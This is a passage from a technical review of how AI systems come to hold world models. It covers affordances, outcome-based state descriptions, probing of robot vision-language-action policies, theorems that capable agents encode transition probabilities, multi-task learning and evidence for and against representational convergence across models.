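where P(· | s, a) gives the actual probabilities of the next states. The distance d is half the sum of the differences between the intended and actual probabilities, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The affordances are then the pairs of a state and an action in which the action satisfies its intent.

In an empty room of 3 × 3 squares, for example, an agent with four possible moves has 36 pairs of square and move. If the intent is to change position, 24 of these pairs are affordances, and in the other 12 the agent runs into a wall. If the intent is to move one square left, only six pairs are affordances.

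Under this definition, an affordance depends on the agent's abilities and on the intents someone has chosen to consider, but not on the current reward. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to someone who is about to go to bed and would be better off without it. In the earlier example of the key and the two boxes, the key affords picking up whether the agent has to put it into box A or box B, although the best action may differ. The car affords this agent nothing in either task, but it would afford lifting to a crane.

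A system could plan with a model built from intents in place of the true dynamics. Suppose that the intended and actual probabilities differ by at most ε in total for every state and action. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that the resulting policy loses at most

2εγR_max / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, where R_max is the largest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the loss is at most 1.8, and the largest possible total reward is 10.

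They also consider a system that has to learn its model from data and models only the affordances, treating every other action as impossible. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × (2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π| / δ) / 2n)).

Here |AF| is the number of affordances, |Π| is the number of policies that could be best given those affordances, and n is the amount of data. A smaller set of affordances leaves fewer policies to choose between, so the system needs less data to choose well, but it may also exclude useful actions or fit the true dynamics badly. As data accumulate, the square root shrinks, so the system can model more of what it could do and still choose well. A narrow, action-based model can therefore be better for a system with little experience, even one that will later face many tasks.

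### Describing a state by the results of actions

A related idea is to describe a situation by what would happen after each possible sequence of actions. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), which reports research from 2018 to 2021, uses this idea to transfer skills from one task to another. In its motivating example, the skill of unlocking doors should work whatever the colour of the door or the shape of the key, so the system needs a description that is the same for locks that look different.

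They separate the events that can matter for reward, which they call outcomes, from how much a particular task rewards them. The reward for a step is

r = σ · w,

where σ lists the outcomes that occurred and w gives the task's value for each. In one of their examples, the outcomes are stepping on a green tile and stepping on a red tile. One task has w = (10, −10) and another has w = (10, −1), so the second penalises red tiles less. The outcomes themselves are the same in both.

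Two states are equivalent, even if they come from different tasks, when every sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes from both. If "left, then down" leads to a green tile from one state and to nothing from the other, the states are not equivalent. Colour, shape and position make no difference unless they affect the outcomes.

The researchers generated all 660 tasks on six-square grids with one goal and up to two obstacles. These tasks had 2,544 states, but describing the states by their outcomes gave only 370 different descriptions. Most of the merged states came from tasks that were identical apart from the starting square, so much of this reduction is unremarkable. With sequences of three actions instead of six, the number of descriptions fell to 217, and some states that required different behaviour could merge.

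Equivalence over a whole task is strict because an obstacle anywhere can change the result of some long sequence of actions. Vereecken and colleagues therefore also describe parts of tasks. In three of their grid worlds, no state in one is equivalent to a state in another, but two contain a similar vertical corridor. If a system considers only the outcomes of getting through the corridor, every state in one corridor has an equivalent in the other, and a skill learned in one works in both. In their experiments, skills learned from demonstrations considerably sped up learning in new tasks.

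The method also has a theoretical guarantee. If a fixed sequence of actions can always do as well as reacting to events, the best behaviour in one task is also the best in equivalent states of another task that values outcomes in the same way. This covers every task without chance events, but the guarantee can fail in tasks with them. Suppose that in one task an action leads to a state where either of two next actions earns 1 on average. In another task, the same action leads at random to one of two states, each with a different next action that earns 2 while the other earns nothing. Every fixed sequence earns 1 on average in both tasks, so the starting states count as equivalent. But an agent in the second task can see which state it has reached and earn 2 every time.

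Descriptions of this kind consist of actions and their results, but they can serve many tasks. They cover only the outcomes on a list, so a task such as finding the red door would require a new entry.

### Affordances that nobody labelled

Both of these theories take intents or outcomes as given. A network might also learn what an object can be used for while learning something else. Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, using 39 simulated objects from 11 categories. The six affordances they studied were rolling, sliding, stacking, containing, bouncing, and being graspable by wrapping a hand around the object. In each simulation, a single object was pushed or thrown in an empty room. A transformer learned to predict the rest of the object's path from the first part.

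The path consisted of the three-dimensional positions of the object's centre and the eight corners of an imaginary box around it. One version of the model also received pictures of the object. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional vision model on videos of the same kind of event. They then tested whether linear probes could identify an object's affordances from each model's activations, using objects the probes had not been trained on. Guessing would be right half the time.

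The probes did better on the three-dimensional model with pictures than on the video model for all six affordances, often by 4 to 11 percentage points. They also identified which objects can be stacked or can contain things, although no object in the simulations was stacked or filled. Merullo and colleagues conclude that a network can learn about affordances without labels by learning to predict motion.

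An additional test weakens this conclusion. Probes on an untrained three-dimensional network with random weights also beat the video model, so much of the information must have been easy to get from the coordinates. The corners of an object's box, for example, rise and fall when it rolls but stay level when it slides. The box also gives the object's proportions, which could help to identify a container. Training on motion improved results for many but not all affordances, so prediction probably helped, though less than the comparison with video suggests.

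Photographs don't contain such direct clues, and networks trained to name the objects in them appear to represent affordances less well. Wang and Tarr (2020), in *Learning Intermediate Features of Object Affordances with a Convolutional Neural Network*, asked people what they could do with objects from about 500 categories, then trained a vision network to predict 55 of those actions from about 630,000 images. On categories it had not seen, a network that had first learned to name objects was 44.6% accurate, compared with 6.9% for guessing the most frequent actions. In its later layers, objects with similar uses produced similar activity, which did not happen in a network trained only to name objects.

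Bartnik and colleagues (2025), in *Representation of locomotive action affordances*, showed people photographs of indoor and outdoor places and asked which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, would be possible there. They also recorded brain activity with functional MRI and ran the photographs through a range of vision networks. To compare the results, they calculated how dissimilar each pair of photographs was according to the judgements, the brain activity and each network, then tested how well these dissimilarities agreed.

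People's judgements about how they could move through the places sorted the places into distinct groups. Activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to scenes reflected these judgements, beyond what the objects, materials or type of scene could explain. This held whatever task people did in the scanner. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes matched the judgements about movement less well than they matched judgements about which objects were present. Training networks on the ways people could move through each place improved the match, but no network matched people fully.

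The human result is evidence for a representation of action that does not depend on the present task. The network result is more ambiguous, because the method compares overall patterns of similarity, and a network could hold information about affordances that has little effect on its overall pattern. In the title of an earlier conference paper, *Humans and CNNs see differently*, Bartnik and Groen (2023) state that such affordances are represented in the visual cortex "but not CNNs" (convolutional neural networks). The later finding of a weaker match does not support so strong a claim.

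### What robot policies encode

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many include a language model that developers trained on text before adapting it to robots. These networks could in principle combine a general description of the scene with the plan for the current task.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, looked for facts about both objects and actions in OpenVLA, an openly available model. A simulated robot had to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate, in ten tasks that differed in where the bowl started. The researchers listed 224 possible facts about objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and 12 about actions, such as whether the robot was holding the bowl or should move towards the plate. They trained one linear probe for each kind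 of fact on each of 33 layers.

Lu and colleagues expected early layers to encode objects and later ones to encode actions. Instead, the probes were more than 90% accurate for both in most layers. These high scores are weak evidence. The data came from 50 successful attempts in which most objects stayed where they were and the destination was always the plate. The researchers removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames but did not balance the rest. If a fact is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time. The researchers say that the lack of variety made probing much easier and may have hidden a difference between layers.

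In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict changes in the environment from one moment to the next, instead of its states. The probes did better with the model's intermediate activations than with simpler encodings of the scene. They conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model. But the same activations determine the robot's next movement, which accounts for part of how the scene will change.

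A more demanding test is whether a policy's activations show what would happen if the robot made movements it might not choose. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of the model. The instruction was to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. From each of 404 states, the researchers had the simulated robot try 32 different sequences of eight movements each and recorded where the mugs ended up.

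Ordinary linear probes on the last layer predicted the mugs' present heights well (R² of about 0.96) and their horizontal positions less well (0.58 to 0.87). Jeong and colleagues then trained probes that also received a description of the movements. These predicted how far each mug would move in each direction with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. The researchers conclude that the model encodes what an action will do to the objects as well as their present state.

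However, the probe gets much of its information from the movements themselves. A simpler probe, which assumed that a given sequence of movements has the same effect in every state, reached 0.80 to 0.95. The activations add information about how the effect depends on the situation, which raised the result by 0.03 to 0.10. Part of this gain could come from a single fact, whether the robot is holding the mug, since a mug in the gripper moves with the arm.

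The researchers also tried to control the robot by editing its last layer. Adding the direction the probe uses to read a present quantity, such as the white mug's distance from its plate, often changed that quantity the wrong way. They found a different direction by calculating how changes in the last layer alter the robot's movements, then choosing the change whose movements would have the desired effect according to the probe. This direction worked in 138 of 140 states. With repeated edits over 2.4 seconds, they could bring the gripper to within 9 cm of the white mug or keep it 20 cm away, compared with 11.8 cm without editing.

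The successful edits don't show that the robot uses a forecast of the mug's movement. The calculation works backwards from the model's outputs, so it would produce edits that change the robot's movements whether or not the robot uses such a forecast.

The activity that guides behaviour can also be a small part of a model's total activity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports an example in another robot policy, π0.5, which uses 50 separate tokens for its coming movements. When the researchers averaged the activations over these tokens, the result no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task. The robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstructed activations still accounted for more than 95% of the variation.

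Jeong and colleagues used a single instruction throughout, so their results can't show whether the mugs would be equally readable if the robot had to move something else. Testing that requires changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) comes closer to this by copying activations between runs with original and altered instructions in two robot policies. Changing the wording affected internal activity more strongly in one policy than in the other, so a finding about how one policy represents objects under different tasks may not hold for another.

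## Why training on many tasks favours a general model

A system with one task can leave out every fact that the task does not use, much as the models fine-tuned on RePlace left out where most objects were. Adding tasks makes this harder. In the example of the seven boxes, a system that only has to say where the watch is needs one location. If somebody may ask about any of the eight objects, each question still needs only one location, but the possible answers together cover all eight objects. A system that can look back at the text may still find a location only after the question is asked, but one that can't look back has to store every object's location in advance.

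Researchers have proved that a system must hold a lot of information about its environment to be broadly competent. It doesn't have to hold this information in a single list, because it could keep a separate record for each question. The evidence on whether systems hold the information in a shared form comes mostly from experiments.

### Working out a probability from an agent's choices

According to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under this theorem, even a fixed rule that prescribes the same action in every state counts as a model. They prove more specifically that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal how likely each of its actions is to lead to each result.

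They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several sequences joined by "or". In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

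The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let P̂ be an estimate that uses only the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1,

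|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The maximum error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or handles deeper goals. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent's error is at most 0.14 at depth 21 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 201 has the same limit as a perfect agent at depth 21. The limit is loose for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, a perfect agent's error at depth 21 can be three times that probability, so the agent may know very little about such events.

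To see how the estimate works, suppose a robot has a 0.7 probability of success each time it tries to lift a jar. A researcher gives it a goal, which it meets if it turns left and then succeeds in at most k of ten tries, or if it turns right and then succeeds in more than k of ten. The robot can't influence how often the lifts succeed, so it can only choose between the two alternatives, and its first turn shows which one it chose. The goal has a depth of 21, because each of the ten tries has two sub-goals (making the attempt and getting the required result) and the turn adds one.

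The chance of at most k successes is the sum, for r from 0 to k, of

[10! / (r!(10 − r)!)] × 0.7^r × 0.3^(10 − r).

Around the middle of the range, this gives:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | at most 8 |

The best agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 7. This is the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of tries multiplied by the probability, so dividing 7 by the 10 tries gives an estimate of 0.7. The procedure that Richens and colleagues give subtracts a half from 7 before dividing, which gives 0.65. The estimate of 0.7 matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, because any true probability from about 0.65 to 0.74 would produce the same switch.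 This range is narrower with more tries and wider with a less competent agent. With δ at 0.2, the agent must still switch at 7, but with δ at 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version, which compares runs of identical results, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For the jar, the probability of ten successes in a row is 0.028, of two failures in a row 0.09, and of three failures in a row 0.027. The best agent would therefore choose ten successes over three failures but not over two, which gives an estimate of about 0.72 for P.

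The agents in this test had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals up to depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but in practice good average performance was enough for the procedure to work. These agents were designed to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

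### Where the guarantee weakens

An agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action does not need to know these probabilities. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If two grips are equally likely to lift the jar, either is a best choice, whether they work 70% of the time or 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals does not narrow the range of values any single probability could have. These goals can concern any set of states, so a variety of tasks does not by itself require an agent to learn the probabilities. The tasks must also depend on how results combine over several steps.

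*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires δ below 0.5, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two alternatives would achieve at least half the best success rate, yet we could learn nothing from its choices. The error limit is also looser. For the jar and ten tries, it is about 0.32 even for a perfect agent, compared with 0.14 in the original theorem. Cifuentes also proved that, for agents that do not choose at random, the simpler questions about runs are enough, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

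The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this depends on how the goals are set. They refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. There is no penalty for taking a long time, so after the first action the agent can move at random until it reaches the right state. It only needs to know which alternative is likelier. If the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent would not need to know the transition probabilities, because its best behaviour would not depend on them.

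Real agents may not meet the theorem's condition for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose choices depend only on the present state and the goal. It proves that, for any δ below 1, every imperfect agent of this kind falls short of the required success rate on some sufficiently deep goal. An agent can also succeed with a completely wrong model of events that its plans never rely on. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Their procedure needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can certify what an agent knows about a familiar environment but can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar one.

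### One task in many environments

A system may instead have a single task in changing circumstances. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved an earlier theorem for this case in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model records which variables influence which others, so it predicts what happens when someone deliberately changes one.

Suppose a system estimates whether a jar is full from the reading on a scale. If somebody jams the scale at 500 grams, the system should ignore the reading. If somebody empties most of the jars, it should keep using the reading but start from a lower probability that a jar is full. The usual correlation between fullness and weight isn't enough to determine the right response to each change. The system also has to represent that the contents affect the reading and not the reverse.

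Richens and Everitt consider agents that know what has changed and respond to it as well as possible. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, one can work out from such an agent's choices the causal structure and probabilities of every variable that influences its payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best response, the error in this reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall. As with the jar, the proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice switches, here as the mixture of changes varies.

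The theorem covers only problems in which the agent's decision does not change the environment in ways that affect the payoff, so it applies to classifying jars but not to moving them. The resulting model is also specific to the task, and leaves out the jar's colour if colour does not affect the payoff, however many environments the system must handle.

Richens and colleagues point out, however, that coping with changed environments requires some knowledge that pursuing many goals does not. Suppose a switch and a lamp change within the same time step. To plan, an agent needs to know how likely each combination of switch and lamp states is after each action. But it generally can't tell from those probabilities whether the switch controls the lamp, which it would need to know to predict what happens when somebody removes the bulb.

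### From a policy to an internal model

None of this shows that an agent divides the world into objects. The theorem about goals treats each state as a single item. In the earlier example of the key, the car and the two boxes, we could number the 12 states at random. A model that gave the correct probability of moving from state 4 to state 9 would satisfy the theorem, even if it did not record that both states contain the same key.

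That example also shows that the theorem's result depends on the list of goals. The agent can't move the car, so it can't get from states with the car at box A to states with the car at box B, and the theorem doesn't apply. If the agent could push the car, the theorem would imply that it must know what happens when it pushes, but only because the list would then include goals about the car. In that sense the model is still derived from tasks, though from a very large number of them.

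Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Zhu notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model if the term is used broadly. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and ten questions about each would give 20,000 answers. An agent that had memorised those answers would pass the test, and a researcher could calculate the transition probabilities from them, even though the agent never predicts anything.

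Such a table is unlikely in practice. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that could handle all of them would need a more compact method. Planning with a model is an obvious candidate. But this is an argument about efficiency, and the proof needs only a small set of goals.

Two other papers look at an agent's memory instead of its policy. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers agents that predict the results of actions well on average. If enough of the prediction questions have clear-cut answers, the agent's memory must distinguish histories that require different answers. This comes closer to an internal representation, but the result is less surprising because the tasks already require predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that observe only their own history, with no label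 identifying their circumstances, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in memory. Neither approach implies that the memory contains a separate entry for each object.

### Many questions about the same thing

Experiments with small networks offer better evidence about format. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, described each stimulus with five hidden variables, which could stand for properties such as a berry's colour and shape. One network scrambled these variables into a pattern with close to 200 dimensions. A second network learned to answer several yes-or-no questions about the stimulus from this pattern. Each question divided the five-dimensional space of stimuli in two with a flat boundary at a random angle.

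The researchers then trained a linear classifier to answer a new question from the second network's activity, using stimuli from only half of the space, and tested it on the other half. The classifier can succeed there only if the network encodes a variable the same way regardless of the values of the other variables. With such an encoding, a classifier that learned to recognise red from round berries can also recognise it in long ones.

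After training on a single question, the network's activity collapsed onto one dimension that held little besides the answer. With eight questions, the new classifiers were more than 90% accurate in the half they had not seen. With nine, a linear readout recovered the hidden variables' values in that half with an R² above 0.8, although training had supplied only yes-or-no answers. After ten, a new question could be learned almost as well from the network's activity as from the hidden variables.

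This happens because the answers to such questions vary along only about five dimensions, however many questions there are, and training strengthens the part of the network's activity that has those dimensions. When Johnston and Fusi instead divided the space into a grid and randomly assigned yes or no to each cell, the tasks had little in common and the network did not recover the variables. But 15 flat-boundary questions still produced a largely reusable format when the network also had to learn more than 45 grid tasks. The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether enough of them depend on the same variables in related ways.

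Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a related theorem for systems that receive noisy measurements and report how confident they are in each answer. Suppose a system judges where a jar is on a table, and the average of its measurements has a typical error of 20 cm. If it is 84% confident that the jar is to the right of the centre, its best estimate must be 20 cm to the right. If it is 69% confident that the jar is in the back half, its best estimate must be 10 cm behind the centre. Together, the two confidence levels give the jar's estimated position. Without noise, the system would be 100% confident in both answers, so its confidence would not reveal how far the jar was from the centre.

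In general, a perfect system must encode an estimate of every hidden variable if there are at least as many questions as variables and the questions' boundaries point in enough different directions. Vafidis and colleagues confirmed this with several kinds of network. For two variables, they trained linear readouts on three quarters of the space and tested them on the rest. Across five recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each step, the median R² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the readouts were trained on the whole space. Transformers did well with only two questions. Performance was poor when there were fewer questions than variables.

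The required answers together give the position, so the network almost had to record it. The format is more informative, because the network could have encoded the position in a way that a readout trained in one region could not decode in another. The theorem also concerns systems that answer all the questions at once. Vafidis and colleagues note that networks that switch between tasks according to context typically do not separate the variables in this way, and most agents pursue one goal at a time. In both studies the network dealt with a single item, so the results do not show that it could represent two jars separately.

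A network's architecture can push its representations further towards discrete categories. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) reports on networks with a layer in which units compete and only the most active stay on. With 20 tasks, three of five networks solved every task perfectly, and those three formed a symbolic code for the hidden variables. With 25 tasks, two of five did. Networks trained on fewer than 20 tasks did not reach the best performance.

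### When tasks share a network but not a record

A network can also learn several tasks without forming a shared representation for them. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) examines a network that learned multiplication, addition and sums of squares using the same internal layers. The weights that read out the three answers were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines below 0.08, which suggests that each task used its own part of the network's activity.

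In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), transformers learned to answer geometric questions about the same 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The input identified each city by an arbitrary number and never gave its coordinates.

How a model represented the cities depended on its training task. Training on distances alone arranged the cities in thread-like structures, angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and compass directions produced fragmented clusters. Linear probes could still recover the coordinates in most cases, so these models held much the same information in different forms. Models trained on two or three tasks had more similar formats, even when they had no task in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main dimensions of the activity formed a recognisable map of the world without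 a probe. Models could not learn to judge whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they learned it alongside any of the other tasks.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task model on them through one task at a time. Agre's friend similarly learned the water cooler's new location for one errand but not for the other. When the model learned the new cities through angles, it could use them much better in all the other tasks, but when it learned them through distances, it could use them only for distances, even though it already had a shared map of the original cities. Combining tasks did not always help, because including tasks like distance kept the new cities from being added to the shared map and made the model worse at using them in other tasks.

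## Whether different models converge on the same objects

In Park's experiment, models trained on several geometric tasks represented cities in more similar formats than models trained on only one. Large AI models differ much more in their training: some learn to name what is in a photograph, others to fill in its missing parts, and others to predict text. If categories came only from tasks, these models should sort things into different categories.

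*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for the hypothesis that neural networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things, and the shadows correspond to the photographs and text in the networks' data.

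### Comparing models by what they treat as close

Huh and colleagues compare two models by checking which inputs each one places close together. They can't compare the activations entry by entry, because the fifth entry in one model has no particular connection to the fifth in the other. They take images with captions from Wikipedia and give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For every item, they list the k nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists.

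With four items and k = 1, the result might be:

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | peach | peach | 1 |
| peach | apple | apple | 1 |
| clock | plate | plate | 1 |
| plate | clock | apple | 0 |

The vision model puts the plate closest to the clock because both are flat and round. The language model puts it closest to the apple because captions often mention plates with food. The score is 3/4. Two unrelated models would score 1/3 on average, since each item has three possible neighbours. For n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

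Huh and colleagues used 1,024 items and k = 10, so the chance level is about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in vision models. The highest score was 0.16, about 16 times chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or poor alignment.

They also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more alike than weaker models were. But at least 60 of the 78 had learned through contrastive objectives, which train a network to place related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart. These 60 differed mainly in their training images, many of them synthetic, so the comparison is better evidence of convergence across data than across tasks.

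One result shows an effect of the task. CLIP models, which had learned from images paired with text, matched language models best, but the match worsened after further training to sort images into fixed categories.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest that having many tasks helps make models converge, because each new task rules out some representations that were adequate before. With the seven boxes, for example, the bare counts are no longer enough once the system must also find the watch. On this argument, a system that has to serve enough tasks ends up with a free-standing representation. They accept that special-purpose systems may not converge. A system that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

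This argument supports shared distinctions better than a shared format. Either a list of locations by object or a list of objects by box could be used to answer any number of questions about the boxes. Two other proposed causes of convergence could narrow the choice of format. Larger models are more likely to get close to the best solution, if there is a single best one. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

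They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is exact. A contrastive learner there ends up with a similarity between events a and b that equals, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each occurring. If P(a) and P(b) are both 10%, unrelated events would occur together 1% of the time, so the value is log 1 = 0. If they occur together 4% of the time, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event also has exactly one image and one caption, the captions occur together exactly as often as the images do, so a vision learner and a language learner learn the same similarities.

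Real captions don't meet this condition, because thousands of different photographs fit "an apple on a plate". Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, as their account predicts.

Even in an idealised world of this kind, the training objective can affect the result. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that two learners with different contrastive objectives end up with all distances in the same order but with different values. A squared distance D in one becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant in the objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. Every item still has the same neighbours, so the choice of objective changes the format of the representation but not the distinctions it contains. But this kind of change in distances explained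 almost none of the difference among real vision and language models.

### Categories that the environment favours

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which attributes convergence to the environment. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information about a physical system that matters far away is usually much simpler than the system itself. For example, a jar of gas contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but its effect on the rest of the room depends on little more than its temperature and pressure. Under the hypothesis, a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same simple summaries, and these are the concepts people ordinarily use.

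The mathematics behind this concerns how information survives as it spreads. Let X be the detailed state of an object, and let M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on be its successively more distant surroundings, each affected by the object only through the one before. The information I that they carry about X can't increase along the way:

I(X; M₁) ≥ I(X; M₂) ≥ I(X; M₃) ≥ …

The amount of information can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. Far from the object, the remaining information passes on almost without loss. Wentworth's "Telephone theorem", named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line, makes this precise.

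Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, formally prove the theorem and explain a related proposal, the redundant information hypothesis. It identifies natural abstractions with information that is repeated across many parts of the world. People can recognise an apple by its skin, core or smell, so observers who encounter different parts of it can still form the same category.

If the hypothesis is right, even systems with unusual goals should form familiar categories, because they can get little other information about distant objects. But a theorem about which information is available does not show which information a system will learn, and training rewards only what helps with the task. What counts as "far away" also depends on the system, because a robot that has to peel the apple needs details that can't be detected from across the room.

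Chan, Lang and Jenner have published the main criticism. They distinguish the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right description of these abstractions. They also criticise the project's progress, research methods and relevance to AI alignment.

A reader commenting on Wentworth's post notes that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. Competing scientific schools suggest that there is often more than one. The Keplerian and Newtonian models of orbits support this point, since they learned different summaries of the same planets and both predicted well.

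Networks can also learn categories that people would not use. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that they probably learn both human and non-human concepts. One network told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which worked on its training pictures but has nothing to do with being a wolf.

### Similarity that comes from size

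*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike purely by chance. One reason is width, the number of entries in each layer's activations. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including distant ones. When the activations have many entries relative to the number of items, CKA gives a high score even to unrelated random numbers, approaching 0.8 in simulations. Another measure is the fraction of each item's k nearest neighbours that two models share. Its chance level for n items is k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

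The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144, even if the models have nothing in common.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this hundreds of times for each pair of models and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then converted the real score s to

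(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s was below τ. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues had. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
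| CKA with a built-in correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction removed much or all of the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on both kinds of measure. However, a version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close items fell to about zero. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are. In the example above, two models could both make the apple and the peach nearest neighbours, while one puts them close to the plate and the other far from it.

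Shi and colleagues question whether the wider convergence disappears. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the layers where it is highest set the threshold. As models grow, this threshold can rise faster than the score. In one family of three language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. But when they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original direction in all four families they studied.

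The neighbour trend also depends on choices in the analysis. In the middle layers of another model family, it went from 0.84 to −0.92 when the researchers stopped cutting off extreme activation values before comparing models. Whether models converge in overall arrangement therefore remains open, and the evidence for local convergence is less secure than it appears from the correction alone.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reported that models also agree on structure beyond local neighbourhoods. They compared models by the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this comparison mostly repeats the comparison of local neighbourhoods.

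### Broad categories and fine details

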